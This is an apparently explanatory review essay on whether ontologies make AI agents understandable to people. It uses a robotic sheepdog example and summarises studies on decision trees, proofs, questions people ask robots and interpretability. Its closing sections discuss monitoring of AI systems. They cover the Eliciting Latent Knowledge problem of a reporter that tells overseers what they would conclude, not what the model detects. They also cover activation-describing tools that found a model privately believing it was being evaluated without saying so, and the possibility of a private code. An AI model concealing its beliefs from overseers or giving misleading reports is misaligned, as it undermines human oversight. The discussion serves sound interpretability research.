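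According to Mirsky and colleagues, an agent can give a plausible account of what a person wants even if it doesn't keep a consistent model of it or fails to revise that model correctly when new evidence arrives. Language models do well on some tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs and goals, but the results vary with how researchers set the task. Over-reliance is also a danger. A fluent reason can make people more willing to accept a recommendation even if the agent based it on something else, and an assistant that tends to agree with its user may withhold a useful correction.

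They suggest combining a language model with an explicit record of the partner's beliefs, goals, intentions and commitments. The language model would propose interpretations of what a person says and does. The record would store each interpretation with its evidence, history and degree of certainty, so that people could inspect it for inconsistencies. This resembles the combination in the inspection robot, except that the record mainly models the teammate rather than the task.

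Mirsky and colleagues propose the combination as a research direction, so it isn't yet evidence for either side. The case for conversation alone is at a similar stage, because it rests on what language models can evidently do rather than on a demonstration that a farmer who can question the dog predicts its behaviour better than one who reads three lines on a screen.

### The advocates' reply

Advocates of ontologies can answer that displays and conversations also depend on concepts. Level 1 of the SAT model includes an agent's intentions, and Chen and colleagues drew on a framework that describes agents in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. A sheepdog that adds up force vectors has no component that is obviously an intention, so someone has to decide which part of the calculation to call one. An operator who reads "intends to collect A" can't see that anyone made this decision, and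 nobody can question it unless it is written down.

*Improving Common Ground in Human-Machine Teaming* (Wray, Kirk and Folsom-Kovarik, 2022) describes how such gaps cause trouble, using hypothetical examples of an operator and an agent who monitor an airspace together. In one, the operator makes a rule for "fast-moving threats", but the agent has no definition of the term. In another, under new tactics, the team should ignore aircraft that aren't heading towards friendly forces, but the agent still follows the old doctrine of identifying everything it can. Wray and colleagues think facts and procedures are easier to align than norms because people have written them down, whereas norms are largely implicit. Their argument supports the advocates, although it comes from analysis and professional experience, not an experiment.

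Other examples in the same paper favour conversation. If the operator mentions "the threats on the left", the agent needs to know whether this means left of the screen or left of the interceptor. A dictionary can list both meanings, but the agent can only tell which one the operator means from the situation or by asking. Wray and colleagues propose that an agent should model what it knows, what its teammate probably knows, and what the two have in common. These models would refer to the agent's task knowledge, but they would have to change from one minute to the next.

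Scali and Macredie (2019), in *Shared Mental Models as a Way of Managing Transparency*, suggest another use for concepts that people agree on in advance. They imagine a human pilot with an artificial navigator. When there are few waypoints, the navigator gives the exact position and order of each. When too many arrive too quickly, it instead describes which areas of the map are most crowded, and gives an exact position only for the next waypoint. Scali and Macredie think this could keep the navigator understandable under pressure, provided the pilot has practised with both kinds of description. An ontology could record how the two relate. They had not tested the idea, and it does not require formal descriptions.

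The reply is right that nobody can design a display without choosing concepts, and that writing them down makes them easier to criticise, but they could be written down in a glossary, a training manual or a code comment. The operator and the programmer could settle what counts as "fast-moving" with one line in a manual, such as "any aircraft above 300 metres per second". A reasoner becomes useful when that line has to be consistent with several hundred others, or when machines from different makers have to apply it in the same way.

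## Do ontology-based explanations help people understand an agent?

People may not understand the conclusions a reasoner draws from an ontology's definitions, even if it keeps several hundred of them consistent. To test whether they do, researchers have to show people explanations and decide what to measure.

Studies could measure whether people like an explanation, whether it helps them predict the agent correctly, or whether they rely on the agent only when it is right. One of these can improve without the others. The farmer with the frozen collar might like the message "driving the flock" and correctly predict where the dog will go, but still rely on it when he shouldn't.

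### Decision trees with more general terms

The most favourable result comes from a study that did not involve a robot. In *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021) aimed to explain two neural networks, one for loan applications and one for heart disease. Nobody can follow such a network by reading its calculations, so they approximated each network with decision trees, which are flow charts of questions that lead to a decision.

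An existing algorithm, Trepan, builds these trees. It collects the network's decisions on many examples and looks for the question that best separates them. That question goes at the top of the tree, and Trepan repeats the search on each branch. It scores a question by its information gain, which is how much the answer reduces uncertainty about the network's decision:

information gain = H(S) − Σ (|Sⱼ| / |S|) × H(Sⱼ)

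S is the set of examples, and Sⱼ is the subset with answer *j*. H is the entropy. With two possible decisions, it ranges from 0, when all the examples in a set have the same decision, to 1, when they split evenly.

Confalonieri and colleagues expected people to find general concepts easier to understand than specific ones. Their version, Trepan Reloaded, therefore favours features that are more general in an ontology. Rearranged, their formula is:

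adjusted gain = information gain × log(s) / log(N)

N is the number of concepts in the ontology, and *s* is the number at or below the feature's own concept. Suppose N is 13. Gender has an *s* of 4, counting itself, male, female, and the empty concept that sits below all the others. Being married has no subtypes, so its *s* is 2, counting itself and the empty concept. If gender has an information gain of 0.10 and being married has 0.15, Trepan will test marriage first. The adjusted gains are 0.054 for gender and 0.041 for being married, so Trepan Reloaded will test gender first.

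A feature that isn't in the ontology has an adjusted gain of zero, so it never appears in the tree. The loan ontology had no concepts for credit history or education, although the loan data included both.

The 63 participants were students, friends and acquaintances of the researchers, and 28 of them had doctorates. Each saw trees for either loans or heart disease, in three sizes, without knowing which algorithm had produced them. They used the trees to classify a case, to judge whether a statement about the tree was true, and to find something an applicant or patient could do to change the decision. Here are their average results, with ease of understanding rated from 1 to 5:

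| Task | Algorithm | Correct answers | Time | Rated ease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a case | Trepan | 87% | 43 s | 4.06 |
| Classify a case | Trepan Reloaded | 94% | 24 s | 4.50 |
| Judge a statement | Trepan | 78% | 28 s | 3.83 |
| Judge a statement | Trepan Reloaded | 90% | 21 s | 4.20 |
| Find an action | Trepan | 49% | 117 s | – |
| Find an action | Trepan Reloaded | 67% | 58 s | – |

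With Trepan Reloaded's trees, people made fewer than half as many mistakes in the first two tasks and rated classifying as easier by about half a standard deviation. These trees were slightly simpler in structure, but their advantage in those two tasks remained after the researchers accounted for this. In the third task, answers were more accurate only for the loan trees.

It is less clear that the ontology's distinction between general and specific concepts caused the improvement. Leaving out some features could by itself make a tree easier to use. For example, one published question was whether an applicant's level of education can affect the decision, and anyone who got it with a Trepan Reloaded tree only had to notice that education wasn't in the tree. The study also used only six pairs of trees, so a few awkward Trepan trees could have made a large difference to the results. It did not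 compare the ontology with a simpler remedy, such as asking a loan officer to cross out the obscure features.

The participants never saw the ontology, which only influenced the choice of questions in the tree. So the study supports using an ontology to select what goes into an explanation, but it doesn't show that people benefit from reading the ontology itself.

The study counted an answer as correct if it matched the tree, not the network that the tree approximated. Both algorithms' loan trees agreed with the network on about 93% of test cases. If people's mistakes are unrelated to the trees' mistakes, a person would predict the loan network correctly about 88% of the time with a Trepan Reloaded tree and 82% with a Trepan tree, so most of the benefit would remain.

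The third task is more worrying because an applicant who has been turned down wants to change the network's decision, not the tree's. If that decision depends heavily on credit history, a tree that can't include credit history will lead the applicant to try changing something else.

### Why there are no cell cultures

People who use a reasoner directly do have to read the ontology's own statements. The usual explanation for a conclusion is a justification, a set of axioms that is enough to derive it and contains nothing unnecessary. Matthew Horridge and colleagues have run experiments on what makes justifications hard to understand. An example from Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues (2020), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, shows how a short one can puzzle a reader:

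1. Every cell culture contains a cell and contains only cells.
2. Every cell culture is a material object.
3. Every material object contains an atom.
4. Every cell is a compound.
5. Nothing is both an atom and a compound.

A reasoner infers from these axioms that there are no cell cultures. The justification is complete and each axiom looks reasonable by itself, but most readers will need a minute to find the problem. A cell culture contains an atom by axioms 2 and 3, and everything in a cell culture is a cell by axiom 1, so the atom is a cell. The atom is then also a compound by axiom 4, which contradicts axiom 5.

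Even then, the reader has to work out what to change. The problem is probably the word "contains". In axiom 1 it covers only what a biologist would expect to find in the dish, but in axiom 3 it covers everything down to atoms. The reasoner detects the conflict but not the double meaning, so someone who knows about cells has to repair it.

A proof helps by adding the intermediate steps. Borgwardt and colleagues gave 16 students with some knowledge of logic four medical proofs, including this one. Each student saw one short and one long proof in formal notation, and one of each in English. The students rated the short proofs easier in both formats. The long English proofs were the least popular, with 15 of the 16 students ranking them third or fourth. Some students called the English proofs hard to understand or "annoying".

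The researchers wrote the English by applying a phrase template to each step, which is similar to how ACXON turns a robot's facts into text. The result supports the decision to have a language model shorten ACXON's narratives. But the students rated difficulty, and the published comparison doesn't show which format they understood best.

Later studies clarified this only a little. *In the Head of the Beholder* (Alrabbaa, Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues, 2022) compared proofs that varied in length, layout and interactivity. People preferred shorter proofs, and tree-shaped proofs to text, especially if they were good at logical reasoning. But the team had trouble drawing quantitative conclusions, whether it tested logic researchers or people recruited online.

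### Why a pizza isn't vegetarian

People may also want to know why a reasoner *didn't* reach a conclusion. Suppose an ontology defines vegetarian food as food with only vegetarian ingredients, and lists only vegetarian ingredients for a pizza Margherita. The reasoner won't conclude that the pizza is vegetarian, because nobody has stated that it has no other ingredients. The sheepdog's knowledge base had the same problem when nobody had recorded that the flock was complete.

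*In the Heart of the Beholder* (Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways to explain why a conclusion, such as that a Margherita is vegetarian, doesn't follow from an ontology. A counterexample shows a case where the conclusion is false, such as a Margherita with an extra ingredient that isn't vegetarian. Abduction finds statements that would make the conclusion follow if added to the ontology, such as that a Margherita has no other ingredients.

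In one experiment, 63 computer science students were randomly assigned to see counterexamples, abductive explanations or no explanation. They then judged whether 24 similar statements followed from small ontologies about pizzas and films. Students averaged 21.5 correct answers with counterexamples, 20.8 with abductive explanations and 21.2 with no explanation. The differences were not significant.

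The students may not have needed help, since the group without explanations got 88% right. The study also had fewer than the 158 participants the researchers had planned for. It therefore neither shows nor rules out a benefit on harder problems.

The same paper summarises interviews with 18 regular users of Protégé, a popular program for editing ontologies. They repaired ontologies with no explanation, with counterexamples and with abduction. Sixteen preferred abduction to no explanation, and 15 preferred counterexamples to no explanation. This is encouraging for engineers who maintain ontologies, but a farmer wants to know what the dog will do and doesn't want to repair its axioms.

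### One explanation for several kinds of reader

Abbass and Hunjet hoped that an ontology would let software explain the same event, such as the dog halting, differently to an engineer and a farmer. Confalonieri and colleagues hoped ontologies could similarly tailor explanations to doctors and patients, or to fund managers and bank customers, but left this for future work.

Borgwardt and colleagues came closest to testing this in 2026, with an experiment on whether experts can manage with shorter explanations. They analysed results from 95 of the people they recruited online. Each person studied two proofs in plain English, one about magical artefacts and one about science fiction. Before one of the proofs, they watched a video that taught the background to about half of its steps, which made them "experts" on that proof and "novices" on the other. The proofs started collapsed, and people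 clicked to reveal the steps they needed.

Contrary to the study's hypotheses, experts did not click less, finish sooner or find the proof easier than other participants. Expertise explained less than 2% of the variation in each of these measures, and participants answered the comprehension questions equally well in both conditions.

Practice seems to have mattered more than training for a particular proof. Of the 95 people and seven others whom the researchers interviewed, 77 were faster on their second proof than on their first, but only 46 were faster on the proof they had trained for.

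The interviews exposed several weaknesses in the experiment. Some "experts" unfolded the whole proof because they weren't sure they could trust the video. Participants could pass the comprehension questions without looking at the proof. The instructions also told people to study the proof but not to unfold it unless necessary, and people resolved this contradiction in different ways. The seven interviewees, who knew some logic, tended to find the proof easier after training, but they are too few to support a firm conclusion.

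The result is also hard to apply to human-agent teams. Experts and novices read the same words, so the experiment tested whether prior knowledge reduces the need for detail, not whether an ontology can translate an explanation from one profession's terms into another's. The experts' knowledge also came from a short video about magical artefacts, which is a poor substitute for what a farmer learns in ten years of work.

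A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could record 20 of the sheepdog's halts and use the ontology to explain each one in a farmer's version and an engineer's version. Half the farmers and half the engineers would get their own profession's version, and the rest would get the other profession's. Everyone would then predict what the dog does next. If the translation works, both groups should predict better with their own version. If everyone predicts better with the farmer's version, plain English would be enough for both groups.

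### Liking, predicting and relying

These studies mostly measured what people liked and whether they could answer questions about the explanation itself:

| Study | Participants | Preference or rated ease | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confalonieri and colleagues | 63 volunteers | Better with the ontology | Better with the ontology |
| Borgwardt and colleagues, 2020 | 16 students | Better for short proofs | No comparison reported |
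| Borgwardt and colleagues, 2026: missing conclusions | 63 students | Similar in all groups | Similar in all groups |
| Borgwardt and colleagues, 2026: repairs in Protégé | 18 users | Most preferred some explanation | No comparison reported |
| Borgwardt and colleagues, 2026: trained and untrained | 95 people online | Similar in both conditions | Similar in both conditions |

Only the first study compared explanations made with and without an ontology. In the others, everyone worked with an ontology and the researchers varied the kind of explanation or the training, so the third and fifth studies don't show that ontologies themselves failed. In the third, though, logically correct explanations made no measurable difference to how well the students answered.

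None of the five measured whether people relied on a system only when it was right, and none involved a human-agent team. The robot narratives are closer to that setting, but no readers took part in the evaluation of ACXON. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues interpret most of its readability scores as suitable for an average college student. *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI* (2023) still listed evaluating human understanding among the field's challenges.

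People in live human-agent teams used Van Zoelen's Collaboration Book and liked working with it. But they used its ontology mainly to give the agent instructions, so the results provide little evidence about whether reading ontology-based explanations would help them understand an agent better.

Mercado and colleagues' experiment with unmanned vehicles would be a good model for a test of reliance, because their planner was often wrong. Researchers could give one group of operators an explanation built from an ontology and another group the same facts in a plain table, then count how often each group accepted good plans and rejected bad ones. If the two groups did equally well, the ontology wouldn't be helping the operators, though it might still save the engineers some work.

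### What people ask robots

Even a clear explanation is of little use if it doesn't answer a question people have. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, collected 1,893 questions from 100 people who watched videos of household robots and read short reports of their work, then sorted the questions into 12 categories. They didn't test any ontologies, but readers can work out from their examples what a robot would need in order to answer.

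| Category | Share | Example | What an answer requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details of the task | 21.4% | "What temperature did you cook the food at?" | A record of what happened |
| Abilities | 12.6% | "Can you do that faster?" | A list of abilities and their limits |
| Why | 9.8% | "Why did you put the eggs in the fridge?" | The reason the robot acted on |
| How it knew | 6.4% | "How do you know the difference between clean and dirty dishes?" | An account of its sensors and trained models |
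| Mental states | 6.2% | "Did you enjoy the task?" | A policy on how robots should talk about themselves |
| Potential problems | 6.1% | "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?" | A way to work out what the robot would do |

Questions about the details of the task, time and the state of the home make up 36% of the total. A robot could answer most of these from an ordinary log if it had recorded the right things. An ontology becomes useful when a question uses more general terms than the log. For example, if the ontology classifies wine glasses as breakable, the reasoner can find the two wine glasses in the log when someone asks whether the robot moved anything breakable.

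Ontologies also suit questions about what a robot can do, although someone would have to state that the robot's list of abilities is complete. Otherwise, if ironing weren't on the list, the robot couldn't conclude that it can't iron.

An ontology is less useful for explaining how the robot knew something. It can record that a trained model classified a plate as dirty, but not which features of the image led to that classification.

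To answer why-questions, the knowledge base must include the reason for the robot's choice. The inspection robot's system explains by comparing two runs of a task, but only 28% of the why-questions (about 50 of the 1,893 questions overall) named an alternative. Wachowiak and colleagues point out that people often have an alternative in mind without mentioning it, so a robot might have to guess which one.

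The questions in the dataset also varied with people's experience of robots. People with little experience devoted 23% of their questions to the details of the task, compared with 16% among more experienced people. This group also asked more about the state of the home, while the experienced group asked more about potential problems and how the robot made decisions. A farmer and an engineer might therefore need answers to different questions, which rewording a single explanation wouldn't provide.

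People rated questions about potential problems the most important, at an average of 4.0 out of 5. Why-questions, which explainable AI researchers have studied in detail, came second to last at 3.6. A record of past events can't answer a question about something that hasn't happened yet, but an engineer can sometimes answer it with a reasoner, by adding a hypothetical fact to the knowledge base and seeing what follows from it.

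But the answer may be easy to understand and still be wrong. If the farmer asked what the sheepdog would do about a second stray, the answer from the small paddock knowledge base would be that the dog would collect both sheep at once.

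## Do the ontology's terms match what the agent computes?

The sheepdog's program picks the furthest stray, so the dog won't collect two at once. The farmer gets an answer that is clear and logically valid but wrong about what the dog will do.

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes the process that produced the behaviour, whether or not it is accurate about the paddock. When the collar froze, "driving the flock because every reported position is inside the radius" would have been faithful, even though a sheep was in the gully.

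The reason an agent displays can also be true without being what the agent computes. Suppose a dog learned its job by practising, and its screen shows "going to A because A is astray". A is astray, but the dog learned to go to whichever sheep is closest to the fence, because in practice sessions that was nearly always the stray. The farmer will predict the dog correctly for weeks, until the whole flock grazes along the fence one morning and the dog goes after a sheep that hasn't strayed.

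The risk of this kind of error depends on how engineers connect the ontology to the controller.

### Deciding, describing and teaching

One option is for the agent to decide by reasoning over the ontology. If the reasoner derives that the dog should collect A, and the motors carry out its conclusions, the derivation both causes the movement and explains it. The robot that picks tea over cola because its rules rank tea higher works in nearly this way. If the small knowledge base controlled the sheepdog, the answer about two strays would be faithful, because the dog would try to collect both. Testers could then find the mistake in the dog's behaviour.

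Two gaps remain. The reasoner needs facts, and if a trained model supplies one by classifying A as astray from camera images, the derivation doesn't cover how the model did so, which is the hardest part to explain. A conclusion can also have more than one justification. Suppose one rule stops the dog when its battery is low and another stops it when a gate is open. If both conditions hold and the battery rule stops the dog, a program that searches for a justification afterwards might find the gate rule first. The farmer would then close the gate, but the dog wouldn't move because its battery would still be low. The software can avoid this by storing the derivation it used when it acted.

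Alternatively, a separate program can use the ontology to label a learned controller's behaviour from the outside, but this is much weaker evidence that the terms match what the controller computes. Abbass and Hunjet define "pursuing" as steering towards the *predicted* position of a moving target. Suppose one dog does this and another steers towards the sheep's current position. Their tracks differ only when the sheep turns, so a program that labels tracks would call both "pursuing" while the sheep runs straight ahead of them.

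Researchers often look inside a controller with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a concept in a network's internal activity. If a probe can tell from that activity whether a sheep is astray, the information is present, but the network may not use it to choose the dog's direction. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probes detect correlations, not causal variables. A better test is to alter the activity that the probe classifies as "astray" and see whether the dog changes course.

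When an ontology describes a controller from the outside, its faithfulness has to be measured. Even a well-made ontology with consistent axioms can have labels that don't fit the controller. Close agreement with the controller's outputs isn't enough either. The decision trees for loan applications usually agreed with their network, but they could never have included credit history.

Designers can also use the ontology earlier, to shape what the controller learns. If this works, the labels should fit because the designers built the controller's parts to match them.

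### One lesson for each concept

In *Machine Education*, Abbass, Elsawah and colleagues (2020) propose doing this through scaffolding, the teaching practice of breaking a subject into pieces and putting them in a sensible order. Machine-learning researchers have done something similar since 1993, when Jeffrey Elman taught a network an artificial language by enlarging its memory in stages. Abbass and colleagues complain that most of these researchers concentrate on engineering the data and the model, and make little use of what educators know.

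They start by turning the usual problem around. In machine learning, a program has the data and searches for the model's weights. In machine teaching, the teacher has a model in mind and searches for data that would produce it, preferably as little data as possible. They then divide the data into chunks, one for each lesson, and add two conditions:

Semantic(Γ̂ₜ) ∈ Ont

Linked(Semantic(Γ̂ₜ)) = Ont

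Γ̂ₜ is the chunk of data for lesson *t*, Semantic(Γ̂ₜ) is the meaning of that chunk, and Ont is the ontology. The first condition requires every lesson to teach a concept in the ontology. "Linked" joins the meanings of the lessons in order, and the second condition requires the linked lessons to cover the whole ontology. If an ontology contains collecting, driving and switching between them, a course with lessons on only collecting and driving would meet the first condition but fail the second.

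Each lesson trains its own module of the network, so an engineer should be able to say what a given part does. The order of the lessons would also explain how the network learned the task.

However, both conditions apply only to the data, not to the network's weights, so a course can satisfy them fully while the network learns something other than what the teacher intended.

### Four swarms and two rules

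The paper illustrates the method with an invented problem about recognising types of swarm. Two numbers describe each swarm: the most common time between visits to successive landmarks, and the most common distance between those landmarks. The ontology links swarming to two further concepts, speed and distance. The correct answers come from two rules:

- 3 × Time + 5 × Distance ≥ 150, which Abbass and colleagues label slow swarming over medium ranges
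- 5 × Time + 2 × Distance ≥ 100, which they label fast swarming over longer distances

The boundaries of the two rules cross, which creates four regions. Here is one swarm from each:

| Swarm (time, distance) | 3 × Time + 5 × Distance | 5 × Time + 2 × Distance | Rules it meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 30) | 180 | 110 | Both |
| (30, 5) | 115 | 160 | Only the "fast" rule |
| (5, 30) | 165 | 85 | Only the "slow" rule |
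| (5, 5) | 40 | 35 | Neither |

One network learns the "slow" rule from its own sample of swarms, and another learns the "fast" rule. The researchers then freeze both networks so that further training can't change their weights. In a third lesson, the learner combines the two frozen networks to tell the types of swarm apart. Both frozen networks should output "yes" for the swarm at (10, 30), but only the "fast" network should do so for the swarm at (30, 5).

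Freezing a module after its lesson helps keep its label faithful to what it computes. If an engineer tests the frozen module and finds that it computes what its label implies, later lessons will not change that result. In an ordinary network, later training can change what a part computes without changing its label.

But the labels in this example don't fit the rules. The swarm at (5, 30) travels a long way between landmarks and is the fastest of the four, covering 30 units of distance in 5 units of time. It meets only the rule labelled "slow". The slowest swarm, at (30, 5), meets only the rule labelled "fast".

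Swapping the labels would fix those two cases, but neither rule would measure speed, because speed is distance divided by time and both rules add the two. The swarms at (5, 5) and (20, 20) have the same speed, yet the first meets neither rule and the second meets both, with totals of 160 and 140.

Both networks could therefore fit their training data perfectly and still lead someone to believe that the fastest swarm was a slow one. This can happen because a person assigns the meaning of each chunk of data, labelled "Semantic" in the equations, and no step in the method checks whether it is correct. A reasoner could detect the mistake only if someone had also defined speed in the ontology and recorded each swarm's speed.

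Even with correct labels, a network could learn the wrong rule. Suppose every swarm in the lesson on the first rule had a time of about 10. At a time of exactly 10, the rule is equivalent to "distance is at least 24", so a network that learned only this shortcut would get nearly every training example right. But it would reject a swarm at (30, 15), which meets the real rule with a total of 165.

### From two inputs to a large model

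*Machine Education* reports no accuracy figures for its networks. It doesn't compare them with a single network trained on all the data at once, and nobody was asked to interpret the modules.

Even perfect results on this problem would provide little evidence about large models. Its designers knew both rules beforehand, and each boundary is a straight line. A single artificial neuron with weights of 3 and 5 and a threshold of 150 can represent the first rule exactly, and anyone could read the rule from those numbers. No one has an inequality that defines "threat" or a flock that is about to panic. Developers also train language models on a vast mixture of text in which one page can bear on thousands of concepts, so they could not feasibly sort it into one lesson per concept.

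A drawback of freezing a module is that its concept can't be refined as the agent learns later ones. People usually do refine their early concepts as they learn. For example, a farmhand's idea of a stray changes once he has seen a ewe leave the flock to give birth. The part of the network that combines the modules may also use their outputs for purposes outside the ontology. If a frozen module outputs a number instead of a yes or no, later layers could use a very high number as a sign that the swarm has travelled unusually far.

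The method looks more promising for a small controller with a few well-defined behaviours, such as the sheepdog's. Engineers could train one dog with a lesson for each behaviour and then switch off the module labelled "offset pursuing". If the dog stopped keeping its distance but still collected and drove normally, that would be good evidence that the label describes what the module does.

### A sheepdog that recognises its flock

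Researchers at the University of New South Wales have tested a related idea in simulations of the whole task. In *Swarm Analytics*, Hepworth, Hussein and colleagues (2022) first organised measurements of a swarm into an "ontologically-arranged" collection of information markers. The markers use only the agents' positions to describe individual sheep, one animal's influence on others, and the movement of the group as a whole. One problem behind the work is how to explain a swarm's performance to a human observer.

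*Contextually Aware Intelligent Control Agents for Heterogeneous Swarms* (2022) uses such markers in an artificial sheepdog. The dog watches the flock for a fixed period, and a classifier uses the markers to infer what kind of sheep the flock contains. The dog then selects one of 25 tactic pairs, each combining one of five ways of collecting with one of five ways of driving. The simulated sheep differ in speed, in how strongly the flock attracts them, and in how strongly other sheep and the dog repel them. Seven scenarios used 20 sheep of the same kind, and four used a mixed flock.

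The dog with this ability completed 74% of its missions, compared with 64% for a standard dog that always used the same tactics. It did better in all four mixed scenarios, the main target of the research, but worse in four of the seven uniform ones. It usually finished sooner, but the flock travelled further.

With 110 runs for each dog, chance could account for some of the difference. Besides differing in recognition, the new dog kept to a behaviour for a set time and could start driving before it had collected every sheep, so better timing may have produced part of the gain. It is even harder to tell what an ontology contributed, because the paper describes information markers, not an ontology, and does not compare an organised collection of markers with a plain list of the same measurements.

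All the results concern the task: missions completed, time, distance, sheep separated from the flock, and how often the dog changed its behaviour. No one watched the dog, predicted its next move or read an explanation. In the abstract of a thesis on ontology-guided control, Hepworth predicts more effective teams of people and swarms but mentions no measurement of how well people understood the agent.

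The design does have an advantage for faithfulness that the simulations didn't examine. The dog chooses its tactics based on how it classifies the flock, so an explanation such as "using these tactics because the flock is of this kind" would describe a real cause, unlike a label that another program attached afterwards. It wouldn't explain why the classifier put the flock in that category. The farmer would also want a better name for the category than the paper's codes, such as A7.

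### Concepts that people don't have

So far the designers have known which concepts they wanted. A learned agent may succeed by using concepts that nobody has named.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that people and machines divide up the world differently. Some concepts belong only to people and some only to machines, and they expect that even apparently shared concepts would differ on close inspection. Their example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game surprised experts. AlphaGo may have recognised a general pattern on the board that favoured the move, but people had not yet worked out what it was.

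An ontology can make this situation worse by forcing a program to choose a label even when none fits. Suppose an artificial dog learns to stand still where the lead ewe can see it, which makes her turn and the others follow. The nearest entry in the shepherding ontology might be "patrolling". The farmer would accept this label and expect the dog to guard a gap, although it has no tendency to do so.

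Researchers make the same mistake when they study neural networks. In 2017, OpenAI found a single unit whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a new word for whatever the unit detects, "sentiment" with a subscript M for machine, to remind people that the machine's concept probably differs from theirs in ways nobody has yet worked out.

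They want researchers to coin many such words, and they tested the idea on a language model by training only the list of numbers that represents each new word inside the model. Two of the words conveyed human concepts to the model. One made its responses meet a limit on length, and the other made them more varied. The third stood for the model's own notion of a good response, so it is the only one that conveys a concept from the machine to a person, as the farmer needs.

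Chess provides some evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts. Hewitt and colleagues describe *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, a study by Lisa Schut and colleagues published in its final form in 2025. The researchers searched AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, for concepts that were new to people but teachable, then taught them to four grandmasters. The grandmasters were able to learn at least some of these concepts. However, all four had won world championship titles, and the researchers chose such players because they were the most likely to understand AlphaZero's strategies, so a farmer with a new robot is less prepared to learn its concepts than they were to learn AlphaZero's.

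*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, describes a harder version of the problem, which it calls "ontology identification". The task is to find how the categories in which an AI system represents the world correspond to human ones. "Ontology" here means the system's categories, whether or not anyone has written them down.

The frozen collar shows why this is difficult. Suppose the dog's controller is a large network, and engineers train a second program to answer the farmer's questions about what the controller has detected. They can mark its answers only in cases the farmer can check. In those cases, a program that translates what the controller represents into the farmer's terms would get full marks, but so would one that predicts what the farmer would conclude from the screen. When a collar freezes, the controller may register that one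 sheep's movements no longer match the others', although the farmer has noticed nothing. The translator would then report a missing sheep, while the predictor would report a complete flock.

Marking more answers of the same kind won't distinguish the two programs, since they agree on every case the farmer can check. A better ontology file won't distinguish them either, because it would give both programs the same well-defined vocabulary, and the predictor would use it to produce false answers.

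In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues as a working hypothesis that we can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. With later improvements in architecture but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. If this holds widely, the mismatch is smaller than Hewitt and colleagues suppose, and designers could match many of an ontology's terms to parts of a network. They would still need to check each match, because "sentiment" also looked like an easy interpretation.

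### Turning internal activity into text

A language model can describe a concept that has no entry in any ontology. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic are using this ability to examine the models themselves.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of a network's mechanisms but now concentrates on research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This is partly because a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what it computes. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Lindsey reports good progress on tools that translate internal activity into text. Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on such tools, but the team does not consider the tools reliable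 enough to be the main safeguard.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for describing a model's internal state in words. The method starts with two copies of the model being examined. The first copy receives a list of numbers from inside the model and writes a description. The second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. The researchers train the pair to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original numbers, so the description has to carry information about the model's internal state.

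This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable. In principle, the two copies could settle on a private code in which "sheep" meant something unrelated to sheep, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training. While checking Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they used the descriptions to find cases where the model believed someone was evaluating it but did not say so, then used other methods to support those findings.

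*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, notes that the descriptions can contain false claims and vary with the network layer they come from. It also cites stronger evidence from some examples in which researchers edited a description and the model's output changed as a result. This suggests that those descriptions captured something the model was using, which a probe alone can't establish.

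Other tools return single words or fragments. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report preliminary work on a "lens" that reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculations. The improved version more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. But the lens can only return tokens in the model's vocabulary, so it would represent a pattern like the one behind AlphaGo's move with the nearest available word.

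A full sentence could describe behavior that nobody has named yet, such as the dog "waiting where the lead ewe can see it until she turns". But its words don't have fixed meanings. "Stray" might mean a sheep outside the radius in one description and a sheep facing the wrong way in the next, and a farmer reading both wouldn't be told that the meaning had changed.

### Adding the missing concepts

Advocates of ontologies can reply that designers are free to add new concepts. Once engineers have worked out what the dog is doing with the lead ewe, they can call it "lead-turning" and define it as standing still in view of the lead sheep until that sheep changes direction. The farmer can learn the term from a few video clips, and other dogs can use it in their messages.

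The reasoner can help fit the new concept in with the old ones. For example, lead-turning might bring in a stray and move the flock towards the goal at the same time, so the engineers might classify it as both collecting and driving. The reasoner would then report a conflict with the axiom against doing both at once, and the engineers would have to decide whether that axiom was right in the first place.

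This reply fits well with what Hewitt and colleagues propose. They accept that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept at enough length, but they argue for new words because a short name is easier to use and to combine with others, as in "houseboat". An ontology is a reasonable place to keep such names, with their definitions and their relations to older terms.

But someone has to discover the concept before adding it, which is most of the difficulty. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that having a name for a concept doesn't mean that anyone understands it. If engineers can't define a machine's concept in familiar terms, the new entry may amount to "whatever this part of the network detects". A reasoner can derive consequences from such an entry, but the farmer won't understand them any better than the entry itself.

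A term that matches what the agent computes can also stop matching as the agent learns. After the engineers have defined "lead-turning", for example, the dog may learn that moving slightly works better than standing still. The log will continue to show "lead-turning" until someone tests the label against the controller again.

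## Can an ontology help assure that an agent is trustworthy?

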